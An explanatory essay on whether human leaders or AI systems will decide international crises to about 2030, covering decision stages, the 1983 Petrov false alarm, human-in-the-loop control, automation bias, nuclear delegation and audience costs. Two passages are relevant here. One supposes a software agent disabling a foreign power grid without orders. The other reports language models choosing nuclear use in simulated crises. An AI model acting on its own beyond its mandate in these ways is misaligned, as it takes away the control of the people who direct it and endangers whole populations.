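# Will human leaders or AI systems decide international crises involving AI in the coming years?

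## What it means for a person or a machine to decide a crisis

An international crisis is a confrontation between states with high stakes, little time and a real chance of war. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the best-known case. Scholars have mostly explained such crises by what leaders believed, which advisers they trusted and how they read the other side. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that theories of war and peace rest on the idea that human judgment drives decisions about conflict.

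Artificial intelligence (AI) has started to change the work that supports those people. Armed forces use it to sort sensor data, identify targets and draft plans, and US commanders reportedly relied on it heavily in the 2026 war against Iran. Experts disagree about whether it will also change who decides.

Whether leaders or software decide crises affects how governments should try to prevent them. If leaders still decide, the danger lies in their misjudgments, rivalries and domestic politics, and a government that puts all its effort into testing software will miss it. Hotlines between capitals and rules about whom a president must consult will come too late to help if software in effect settles the matter.

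The question covers the period to roughly 2030. Most of today's arsenals and chains of command will still be in place then, but AI will have had time to spread through them. A state's nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and rules through which it detects a nuclear attack and orders nuclear use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into these systems. But Shanahan thought such integration was likely within a decade, and that AI's arrival in neighbouring systems was almost certain.

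### The stages of a decision

Shanahan considers it misleading to picture a crisis decision, even one about nuclear weapons, as a single moment when a leader says yes or no. In US doctrine, the president's order comes at the end of a process that also includes managing the forces, planning and monitoring the situation. The process may take minutes if missiles seem to be on their way, but in other cases leaders may have days or weeks.

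*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes that designers can automate four kinds of work: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic, so a single system may gather information almost entirely by machine and leave the final action entirely to people. In a crisis, the people who draw up the options are often not the people who choose one, so it helps to split selection in two. Deciding a crisis then has five stages: detecting, interpreting, listing options, choosing and carrying out.

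Detecting threats already depends heavily on machines. Early-warning radars and satellites use semi-automated equipment to detect possible missile launches, and AI could make them less prone to false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives the example of software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile.

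Interpreting means working out whether the signal is real, who is behind it and what they intend. AI could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or flag a sensor whose readings look faulty. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi cautions that software may be very good at spotting a launch but still lack the political and military context needed to tell whether the launch is a threat.

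At the next stage, staff officers turn the assessment into a list of options for the leader. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) sets out a design for automating this work in military operations. The aim is to automate the planning phase, which runs from analysing the mission, through developing possible courses of action and testing them in wargames and simulations, to deciding on one. So the distinction between offering options and choosing among them can already be small in a system's design, before anyone has used it.

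Commanders often make part of a choice ahead of time, even though choosing seems to be the stage that humans most clearly control. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) describes how US Army and Marine Corps staffs mark "decision points" in a plan and list the response to each set of conditions. A decision-support system is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends one, but does not give the order. If such a system then reports that the conditions hold, the commander has little left to do except agree or object.

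Carrying out a decision can also involve AI, from weapons that steer themselves to software that relays orders. People can still refuse at this stage. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, about thirty centres received the order and only one obeyed. The officers in the others recognised it as a mistake.

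### Authority, influence and the power to stop

Deciding a crisis can mean at least three things: giving the order (authority), supplying the input that changed the outcome (influence), or being able to halt the course of events, whether or not one does so (the power to stop). Law and doctrine usually settle who has authority. Influence is much harder to establish, because it requires a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. The power to stop depends on practical things, such as whether the person knew what was going on and had time to act.

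All three played a part in the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer that night at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites. The military had accepted the satellite system into service only the previous December. Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, has reconstructed the night from interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories because almost no documents exist.

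A computer algorithm processed the satellite data and signalled a missile launch from US territory. A few minutes later it signalled several more, which set off a "missile attack" warning. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the next command centre up that the alarm was false. Although relations with Washington were very tense, he thought a surprise attack was unlikely and expected a real one to involve more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that false alarms happened and that the system was not yet proven. An investigating commission reportedly traced the error to software that misread the signal in difficult light.

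Podvig's evidence is that the alarm appears to have travelled automatically up the whole chain to the General Staff's central command post, followed by Petrov's assessment. Nothing suggests that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm. This points against the popular account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alert to himself. The Arms Control Association relates his later claim that he refused to pass it to Moscow, and Arab News credits him with preventing a mistaken retaliatory strike. If the General Staff had acted on the alarm, the next step was a conference call that would probably have included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who could together issue a "preliminary command". That command only opened the channels through which a launch order could pass. The leaders would normally wait to give the order until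 nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, and even then they could decline to give it.

The sensors and software made a false detection, and Petrov interpreted it. The leadership kept the authority to launch but never had to choose whether to use it.

Influence is harder to judge. The algorithm clearly had some, because it reported a non-existent attack to the General Staff without any person forwarding it. Petrov's report helped to settle the matter, and Chatham House, the London research institute, credits him with calming a situation that could have led to a preliminary command. He told the BBC that nobody above him would have questioned a report that the attack was real. Podvig thinks the higher centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway, and other incidents support his view. In January 1978, for example, a radar commander in the Far East ran his combat computer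 in training mode for a visiting party official, and a simulated Chinese missile attack went to every higher command centre as real. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. But Petrov did not confirm the false attack in 1983, so nobody knows how his superiors would have responded if he had.

Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that Petrov could neither have blocked nor approved a launch, and that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information". Each command level above Petrov could have halted the process. Podvig ranks the Soviet Union's retaliatory posture as perhaps the most important reason its false alarms did not end worse. In the second half of the 1960s, a Soviet commission on how to use the country's missiles recommended a force that could absorb an attack and then retaliate.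 The planners considered launch on warning, which means firing on sensor data before any warhead lands, and rejected it.

How much the interpretation of warning data matters therefore depends on a state's plans. Leaders who plan to wait for explosions before retaliating have time to discover an error, but those who plan to launch on warning have only a few minutes and little except the interpretation to rely on. If AI produced that interpretation, it has a great deal of influence on the decision. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch among the grounds for nuclear use, though Podvig suspects that the underlying procedure has changed little.

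### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually discuss human control in terms of a "loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the common definitions for robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. The terms work the same way outside weapons. A person in the loop must approve each action, while a machine with a person on the loop acts unless that person intervenes.

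These labels describe a formal arrangement, which may give the person little real control. Human Rights Watch, which wants fully autonomous weapons banned, counts a weapon as fully autonomous even with a person on the loop if the supervision is very limited. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supports such weapons, also accepts that oversight fails if the operator is "merely a rubber stamp". A person in the loop can be a rubber stamp too. For example, an officer with ten seconds to approve a strike has authority over it but little power to stop a bad one.

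In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries the account of Bloomberg journalists who saw the text. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates the action, and anticipates others in which AI initiates it "with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

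Terms like "human in the loop" also deal almost entirely with how actions are chosen and carried out, and largely leave out how leaders learn what is happening. A president may personally approve every step while relying on a picture of the crisis that software put together. Shanahan worries that nuclear decision-makers may not know AI has shaped what they see.

Whether that matters depends on how people treat a machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output and to miss errors the machine does not flag. Kahn and colleagues separate two forms of it. In an error of commission, someone acts on bad guidance, as Petrov would have done if he had confirmed the attack. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because no alert came. For example, an operator might overlook a real missile that the software had filtered out as a false track. Kahn and colleagues also cite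 earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of uneven quality. That finding makes the 1983 case less reassuring. Petrov was suspicious partly because his system was new and unreliable, and an officer whose system had been right for ten years would have had less reason to check.

People can also err in the opposite direction by rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues note that in 1988 the combat system of the US warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the identification and shot the aircraft down.

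### Three kinds of AI-related crisis

The most familiar kind of AI-related crisis is an ordinary dispute, such as one over territory or a blockade, between states that use AI. The dispute would exist without AI, which affects it through the five stages.

A crisis may also be about AI itself. One government might demand that another stop training a powerful model, or threaten the data centres and chip supplies that the model depends on. Leaders could make every decision in such a crisis without AI, although they would have to judge a technology that few of them understand well.

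An AI system's own conduct may also cause the harm. Suppose a software agent (a program that pursues a goal across computer networks with little supervision) disables a foreign power grid that nobody told it to touch. No official gave the order, so the test of authority identifies no one who decided the first move. The injured government must still establish who or what carried out the attack, a problem known as attribution, and then decide how to respond.

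Any of these can turn into a war through escalation, a step that makes a conflict more intense or wider. Controlling escalation means being able to take such a step, withhold it or reverse it. For example, a government may be free to send a drone swarm across a border but have no way to call it back.

### Three views of who will decide

On one view, presidents, prime ministers and their advisers, who answer to domestic politics, will keep making the choices that raise or lower the danger. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, took a similar view of targeting, saying that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, according to Arab News. Humans could keep that authority and still be influenced by AI when they decide.

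Another view is that machine advice will settle much of the decision before it reaches the leader. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could start a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information. On their account, the danger would remain even if a human gave every order.

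The most radical view is that leaders will deliberately hand some decisions over to machines entirely. The Soviet Union considered a version of this for Perimeter, its backup system for passing on a launch order after an attack had destroyed the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that leaders have a motive besides speed, because a nuclear threat may be more believable when the leader who makes it has given up the power to call it off.

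## The case that leaders will keep the decision

Most people who expect leaders to keep the decision accept that AI will spread through the armed forces. They argue that software cannot supply the values a crisis decision needs, that leaders and generals want to stay in control, and that nobody can yet build a machine reliable enough to trust with nuclear weapons. Better AI would weaken some of these arguments much more than others.

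### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) makes the argument about values and concludes that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. Avi Goldfarb studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay studies military technology. They set out the steps of that argument in an earlier Brookings Institution essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020).

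A decision can be divided into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as identifying a ship in a photograph or forecasting the weather. Judgment means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives an everyday example: software may predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

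When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter to go with it. In the same way, machine learning has made prediction easier, which raises the demand for judgment, because organisations will make many more predictions and someone has to decide what to do about each one. Good data also becomes more valuable, since predictions depend on it. In war, data is usually poor and judgments are hard, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces that adopt AI to need more human judgment than before.

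Suppose a navy is blockading a port during a crisis, and a freighter owned by a foreign nuclear-armed state is heading for it. Software combines radar tracks, port records and satellite images, and estimates a 60% chance that the ship is carrying missile parts. The president has to decide whether to stop it. Let p be the probability of missile parts, M the harm of letting them through, and B the harm of boarding a harmless ship. Stopping the ship has the lower expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when p is greater than B / (B + M).

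A president who thinks a wrongful boarding would be three times as bad as letting the missiles through should stop the ship only if the probability that it carries them exceeds 75%. A president who thinks letting the missiles through would be three times as bad as a wrongful boarding should stop it at anything above 25%. If the estimate is 60%, the first would let the ship pass and the second would stop it, and they couldn't use the radar data to determine which of them is right about the harms.

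The argument has a limit, because if better sensors raised the estimate to 95%, both presidents would stop the ship despite their different values. But a crisis seldom depends on a single fact. The president also needs to know how the other government will react to a boarding, and there is very little data on how that government behaves under its current leader in a confrontation like this one.

Goldfarb and Lindsay do expect machines to take over wherever people can specify in advance what to do in each situation. A commander can then make one judgment and have machines apply it many times, for example by ordering patrol drones to turn back every tanker from a certain port. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that many drones and other weapons already have fully automated modes for engaging targets. The last column of the table below applies Goldfarb and Lindsay's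 four categories to the blockade.

| Data | Judgment | What Goldfarb and Lindsay expect | Their example | In the blockade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Clearly defined | Machines have the advantage | Logistics and administration | Scheduling fuel for the patrol ships |
| Sparse | Clearly defined | Automation is risky | Targeting errors | Boarding any ship that fits a profile built from a few past cases |
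| Plentiful | Difficult | People and machines work together | Intelligence and planning | Tracking thousands of ships and choosing which to watch |
| Sparse | Difficult | People have the advantage | Strategy and command | Deciding whether to stop this freighter |

They also expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, an enemy will try to change the problem. In the blockade, the other side could falsify the freighter's records, which would corrupt the prediction. It could also put refugees on board, which would leave the prediction accurate but make the judgment much harder.

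The argument is dated in one respect. In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay could treat AI as a better way of making predictions, because its recent advances had little to do with automating the human mind. Language models can now draft plans, evaluate them against a stated goal and generate arguments for one of them. Lovén's *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) describes the idea that prediction is abundant and judgment scarce as a near-consensus, and argues that this has now reversed.

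Some military writers have similar doubts. A 2025 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, says planners should assume that human intuition has no inherent advantage over AI. A 2026 article in the same journal calls keeping human decision-makers central "a nice, comforting idea" that will probably work in certain kinds of operations. A commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank, supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that AI makes human involvement more important, but says the line between machine prediction and human judgment will increasingly blur.

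The split between prediction and judgment now looks weak as a claim about what machines can do. A language model could put figures on the harms in the freighter case, based on the president's past speeches and decisions. Judgment would then be another prediction, about what the president would want. That prediction might be poor, since no president has faced many crises, but human advisers have to guess from the same limited record.

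The split is easier to defend as a claim about whose values should count. The model's figures for how bad each outcome would be are only a guess until someone with authority adopts them, and voters and allies will hold the president responsible for what follows. But this protects only the president's authority to set those figures. Working them out takes time, and a president with ten minutes may accept the ones that came with the software.

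### The wish for control

Leaders and armed forces might refuse to hand over the decision even if AI became good enough to make it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) asks why any military would fully automate its early warning of nuclear attack, as some accounts of AI risk assume. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they test them strictly. The US military has been slow to put AI into critical systems partly because it fears it cannot fully validate those systems.

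Armed forces also like full control of their weapons, especially weapons of mass destruction. In 2016 the US Air Force was developing the B-21, a bomber that can carry nuclear weapons. General Robin Rand, who ran the command responsible for it, said the service was planning on a crewed aircraft and added, "I like the man in the loop."

Armed forces already use plenty of software with known security flaws, but Horowitz says such software works well until somebody hacks it. An algorithm trained on inadequate data can fail even if nobody attacks it, and an enemy may be able to hack it as well.

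Horowitz adds that leaders avoid tying their hands because they want to control escalation. Tying one's hands means making a threat believable by making it damaging or impossible to back out. On this point Horowitz cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, whose *Untied Hands* (2025) disputes one of the most influential ideas in the study of international relations.

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The idea that leaders can make such a threat believable by tying their own hands comes mainly from the economist Thomas Schelling, who developed it in the 1950s and 1960s. He and later scholars described several ways to do this. A government could let a crisis become dangerous enough to slip out of control, a tactic called brinkmanship. It could station a few troops abroad whose deaths would force it to respond, or make public commitments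 that carry audience costs, the political price a leader pays at home for backing down. It could also give the decision to a computer.

Reiter argues that leaders rarely tie their own hands, because they may then have to fight a war that the country would rather avoid. When they do, Reiter finds, they do it as loosely as they can. The book's introduction reports that crises have almost never escalated into war by accident since 1945. Two datasets of coercion attempts involving nuclear-armed states contain no case of successful brinkmanship, with the partial exception of the Cuban missile crisis. Every alliance treaty since 1945 has wording that lets a member stay out of a war without violating the treaty. Gleditsch, a political scientist at the University of Essex, thinks the book shows how often persuasive theories fail when scholars check them against the historical record.

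In a later chapter, *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, Reiter finds that no state has given a computer the power to carry out a threat of war. The hardest case for this claim is Perimeter, the Soviet backup launch system, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe in *Out of the Loop*. Once someone had switched it on, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

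Reiter seems right that Perimeter could not start a war by itself, but Soviet leaders had let a machine determine when someone else could order a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz also note that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan predelegated the authority to use nuclear weapons in various circumstances. Predelegation means giving a subordinate or a machine permission in advance to use force under set conditions. Leaders have evidently been willing to give up some control over nuclear use, at least to other people.

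Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. In September 2023 they gave 800 British adults a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks its forces with missiles or strike aircraft. About half read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, and the rest read that a computer would. Those told that a computer would decide put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and 20% of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of the other group. A second survey of the public and a survey of 117 members of Parliament also gave some support to the idea that automation strengthens a threat, but the results were not fully consistent.

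These results are compatible with Reiter's argument. Reiter accepts that some ways of tying hands would work, and thinks leaders avoid them for that reason. The surveys measured how the target of a threat reacts, not whether a leader would give up the ability to back down to get that reaction.

A more serious difficulty is that leaders may delegate the decision for fear of losing. In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin warned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and AI could leave a US president too little time to decide on a response and transmit the order. They suggested that the United States might need an automated, AI-based response system. Five years later they returned to the proposal in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing China's nuclear expansion and Russia's nuclear threats. US policy instead keeps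 a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

Horowitz concedes that a military that feared losing its leadership to a first strike might in theory be more likely to automate its early warning. Russia fits this argument least well. In 2018 Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, then under development, that would carry a nuclear weapon, although experts disagree about how close it is to deployment. Horowitz also thinks that political leaders who expect wars at machine speed could clash with generals reluctant to adopt unproven technology. On this account, how much risk a state takes with AI depends mainly on how confident it is in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

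More reliable AI would remove one reason for caution, the fear that the system will not work. It would not reassure a leader who wants to keep the option of backing down, because a machine that always carries out its threats removes that option. Reiter's argument therefore looks more durable than the argument from reliability. But the historical record is weak evidence for it, because no computer could have managed a crisis for most of the period since 1945, and leaders therefore had little to turn down. Horowitz says there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how advances in algorithms will affect nuclear stability.

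In states that are confident of surviving a first strike, leaders' wish for control will probably keep launch decisions with people until about 2030. It is a much weaker safeguard in a state that expects to lose its leaders or weapons in the first few minutes of an attack.

### Deception and missing data

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the defence analyst Peter W. Singer (2026) responds partly to a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. He points out that such a study is realistic only if a leader has already handed the decision to a model or would consult one before a nuclear strike, and he considers both very unlikely.

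One reason leaders may keep the decision is that AI systems lack adversarial robustness, the ability to keep working properly when an opponent manipulates the data they receive. A nuclear decision system would have to be extremely robust, because a rival who could feed it false signals might be able to trigger a launch or prevent one. Engineers have found this robustness very hard to achieve.

Another reason to expect leaders to keep the decision is that no data exist on fighting a nuclear war. Horowitz makes the same point about early warning, where developers would have to train any AI system on simulated attacks. If the simulation's designers are wrong about what an attack would look like, the software will learn their error, and a test based on the same simulation will not reveal it.

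However, human decision-makers have never been through a nuclear war between two nuclear powers either, and they are also easy to fool. Singer notes that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. In 1983, Petrov had no examples of a real attack and had to reason about what one would look like. A language model can reason in a similar way, so the lack of data is most serious for software that only matches patterns. But nobody can check any kind of system's performance against real cases before relying on it.

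Governments have also trusted unreliable systems. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Soviet officials used it even though the lack of data on nuclear war made it unreliable, and they fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Its bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts how a US Air Force general, Leonard Perroots, realised what was happening and advised his superiors not to respond in kind.

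The technical arguments explain why leaders should not delegate a nuclear decision. Singer expects that they will not, for political reasons. Leaders are usually confident in their own judgment, and Singer doubts that they would defer to AI even on a Supreme Court nomination. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making.

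Armed forces also have less use for AI in nuclear war than in other kinds of fighting. AI helps them find and strike moving targets repeatedly over weeks or months, but they choose most nuclear targets in advance.

This evidence is fairly good on who will hold the authority to launch. The Chinese procurement study is the weakest part, because a government might well keep its most sensitive nuclear projects out of published requests. Singer is less convincing on how much AI will influence leaders, because self-confidence may protect them from advice they dislike but protects them much less from advice that agrees with what they already think.

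### What human control does not guarantee

These writers do not claim that human decisions are safe. Singer thinks AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war. Governments that believe that coming second in AI means losing all their power will feel less secure the harder they compete. They may also misjudge what the technology can do. Before the First World War, many leaders believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and this belief hastened the war. These technologies actually favoured the defender, which led to four years of trench warfare.

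Singer also worries that leaders may have too little time to decide. Manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance, can get much closer to a target before sensors detect them, so they could cut the time for a nuclear decision from roughly 15–30 minutes to less than ten. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, some of the most dangerous options came up in the first few days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

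Goldfarb and Lindsay expect different problems. If more people have to exercise judgment, responsibility becomes harder to assign and more officials can block a decision. They expect enemies to aim disinformation at the people whose judgment matters most, and they think wars could drag on without a clear result.

Reiter thinks commentators greatly exaggerate the risk that crises will run out of control. Writing in July 2025, he pointed to that year's fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States, in which all sides carefully limited escalation. Iran, for example, attacked a US base that it knew had missile defences. The next year the United States and Israel fought a much larger war with Iran, and US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Singer says nobody has linked the decision to go to war to the fears about AI that dominate research on the subject. Leaders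 kept control of the decision to fight, which is consistent with Reiter's view that states go to war because they choose to.

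## How domestic politics drives leaders in a crisis, and what AI changes

Even if leaders keep the decision to fight rather than delegate it to AI, voters, party rivals and generals can punish them for starting a war, losing one or backing away from one. These groups therefore influence what leaders do in a crisis without making the final decision. AI could change that influence by changing what these groups believe is happening, even if it has no role in the chain of command.

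### Why backing down can cost more than fighting

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) gives the standard account of this pressure. It models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers politically at home, and this "audience cost" grows as the public confrontation goes on.

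Suppose two governments claim the same island, which is worth 100 to each of them. In a war, each side would have a 50% chance of winning the island and would lose 70 in lives and money. The expected value of war is 0.5 × 100 − 70 = −20. A leader who gives up the island without a fight gets 0, so backing down is the better choice.

Now suppose the leader has publicly threatened war, and backing down would carry an audience cost of 30. Backing down is worth −30 and war is still worth −20, so the leader fights. Let V be the value of the stake, p the chance of winning, c the cost of war and a the audience cost. The leader prefers to fight when a is greater than c − pV, which is 20 in this example.

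Because the cost grows, timing matters. The table below assumes that it rises by 10 for each day of public confrontation.

| Days of confrontation | Audience cost | Value of backing down | Value of war | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 | Back down |
| 1 | 10 | −10 | −20 | Back down |
| 2 | 20 | −20 | −20 | Neither |
| 3 | 30 | −30 | −20 | Fight |

The leader may never face this penalty. If the other government has made no threats of its own, it can either fight a war worth −20 or concede and get 0, so it concedes and the leader who made the threat gets the whole island. The threat is also evidence that the leader will fight, since a leader with no intention of fighting would be less willing to risk the penalty. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is less likely to back down, and that democracies should be able to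 signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states can.

The danger comes when both leaders make threats. After three days, each would rather fight than back down, so they fight a war worth −20 to each. Either could have conceded on the first day without political damage.

This example ignores that wars can be unpopular. If the leader would also lose 15 in support by fighting, the value of war falls to −35, and an audience cost of 30 no longer makes war the better choice. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, therefore compared backing down after a threat with all of a leader's other options, including fighting. They found that audience costs can become very large relative to the approval a leader loses by going to war. But where war is the more unpopular option, they note, a democratic leader's threats are much less believable.

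### Whether anyone punishes an empty threat

The first direct evidence came from survey experiments in Tomz (2007), *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. Tomz compared how people judged a president who threatened force and then backed down with how they judged one who stayed out from the start. People judged the president who backed down more harshly under a wide range of conditions, and their disapproval grew when the president had escalated further before backing down.

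In early 2023, political scientists repeated the experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 attentive respondents in each country. They found an audience cost in all seven, but the average effect was about half as large as in the original experiment.

A survey of voters cannot show whether leaders listen to them. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) described a hypothetical crisis to current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Ten gunmen come through a tunnel near the Lebanese border to take hostages, and some of them escape back into Lebanon. Israel's security establishment is divided over whether to attack their bases. The members were randomly assigned to read either that more than 75% of voters wanted the attack and people were demonstrating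 for it, or that more than 75% opposed it and people were demonstrating against it.

The members were more willing to use force when the public supported it. They also believed that defying public opinion on war would do a government serious political damage.

The respondents were experienced politicians. According to the study's supplementary information, 87 of the 288 people the researchers could contact answered, and 43% of the 87 had been ministers or deputy ministers. But the sample is small. If it was split evenly between the two versions of the scenario, the margin of error on the difference between them would be around 20 percentage points. The scenario also made public opinion unusually important, because the generals disagreed and the polls were lopsided. On the other hand, about three-quarters of the respondents had already left parliament, and they seem to have followed the imaginary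 voters even though they had no seat to lose.

Historians and political scientists who have looked for audience costs in real crises have mostly found little or no evidence of them. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) reviewed crises since 1945, including Suez, the Sino-Indian War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any sign of them. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found none in a dozen great-power crises, according to the encyclopedia entry *Audience cost*.

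Leaders seldom make threats clear enough to be held to. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises in which Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that created a new commitment. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences". When they wanted to retreat, they could say that the other side's action was not the kind they had warned about, that a boycott counted as carrying out the threat, or that the real response would come later in a bigger defence budget. This fits Reiter's finding that leaders commit themselves as loosely as they can.

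Publics also seem to care more about the policy than about consistency. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The few audience costs they found came from publics that were already hawkish and had pressed the leader to make the threat. Such a public would have disliked a retreat even if the leader had made no threat, so it is hard to tell whether it is punishing the bluff or the retreat.

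Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who expect punishment will not bluff, so historians rarely see the punishment happen. Snyder and Borghard agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think the main reason is that empty threats are bad policy. It will be hard to settle this from history alone, because both explanations predict few bluffs and little punishment. Experimenters get around the problem by presenting every respondent with a clear threat followed by a clear retreat, a sequence that real leaders try to avoid.

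The two bodies of evidence are compatible if voters would punish a leader who plainly failed to carry out a threat, but leaders rarely do this. In that case, the public's anger at the other country probably matters more in a crisis than its dislike of broken promises. AI-generated material that inflamed this anger could then put pressure on a leader who had made no threat.

### Pressure from elites, and opinion that follows the leader

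Fearon's claim that democracies generate audience costs better than autocracies has not held up well. Statistical evidence on militarised disputes suggests that democracies are no better at it than most autocracies. An autocrat can face audience costs if elites have reason and opportunity to act together against a leader who backs down, and if foreign governments can see that danger. A ruling party's central committee might pose such a danger, but a dictator who has broken up every rival faction would have little to fear.

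Snyder and Borghard also doubt that authoritarian governments understand threats from democracies the way the theory requires. A president may feel unable to back down because of voters, while the rival government dismisses the threat as bluster. The pressure from voters would then make war more likely without making the threat more convincing.

These findings imply that an AI campaign that persuades millions of voters has less effect on a ruler who answers to a few dozen officials, unless the ruler fears unrest. A forged video could still mislead those officials, and Singer notes that fakes have already misled heads of state.

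Public opinion also follows leaders' decisions. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Israeli Voice Index* (2026) found that at the end of February 2026, shortly before the war with Iran, 53% of Jewish Israelis supported direct Israeli participation in an American attack, while 41% preferred that Israel not take part directly. A flash survey just after the operation began found that 93% of Jewish Israelis supported it, but only 26% of Arab Israelis did. The two surveys asked different questions, so the 40-point gap among Jewish Israelis doesn't show exactly how many changed their minds. But a leader who expects support to jump like this once the fighting starts is under much less pressure from a divided public beforehand.

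However, the jump may occur only when a government launches an attack, which gives people a reason to rally behind it. Calling off an attack gives critics a reason to object. If so, a leader could win public support for going to war more easily than for backing out of a crisis.

### Faked footage

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh 2024) describes a workshop that examined, among other subjects, how fakes might add to the pressure on leaders. Chivvis and Kavanagh, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave technology and regional experts a hypothetical crisis in which China blockades Taiwan. In one part of the scenario, a false video shows Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president.

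Officials in Washington might well suspect that the video is fake, but it could still put immediate pressure on congressional leaders for a tougher response, and proof might come too late to stop the public demands. Even a president who knew the video was fake could therefore face pressure from people in Congress and the public who had not seen the intelligence.

The experts also thought that doubts about what was real would slow decisions. Extra time usually helps in a crisis, but in Fearon's model the audience cost grows while officials deliberate. In the island example, a fake that raised the audience cost from 10 to 30 overnight would end the time left for diplomacy before analysts had finished checking the footage.

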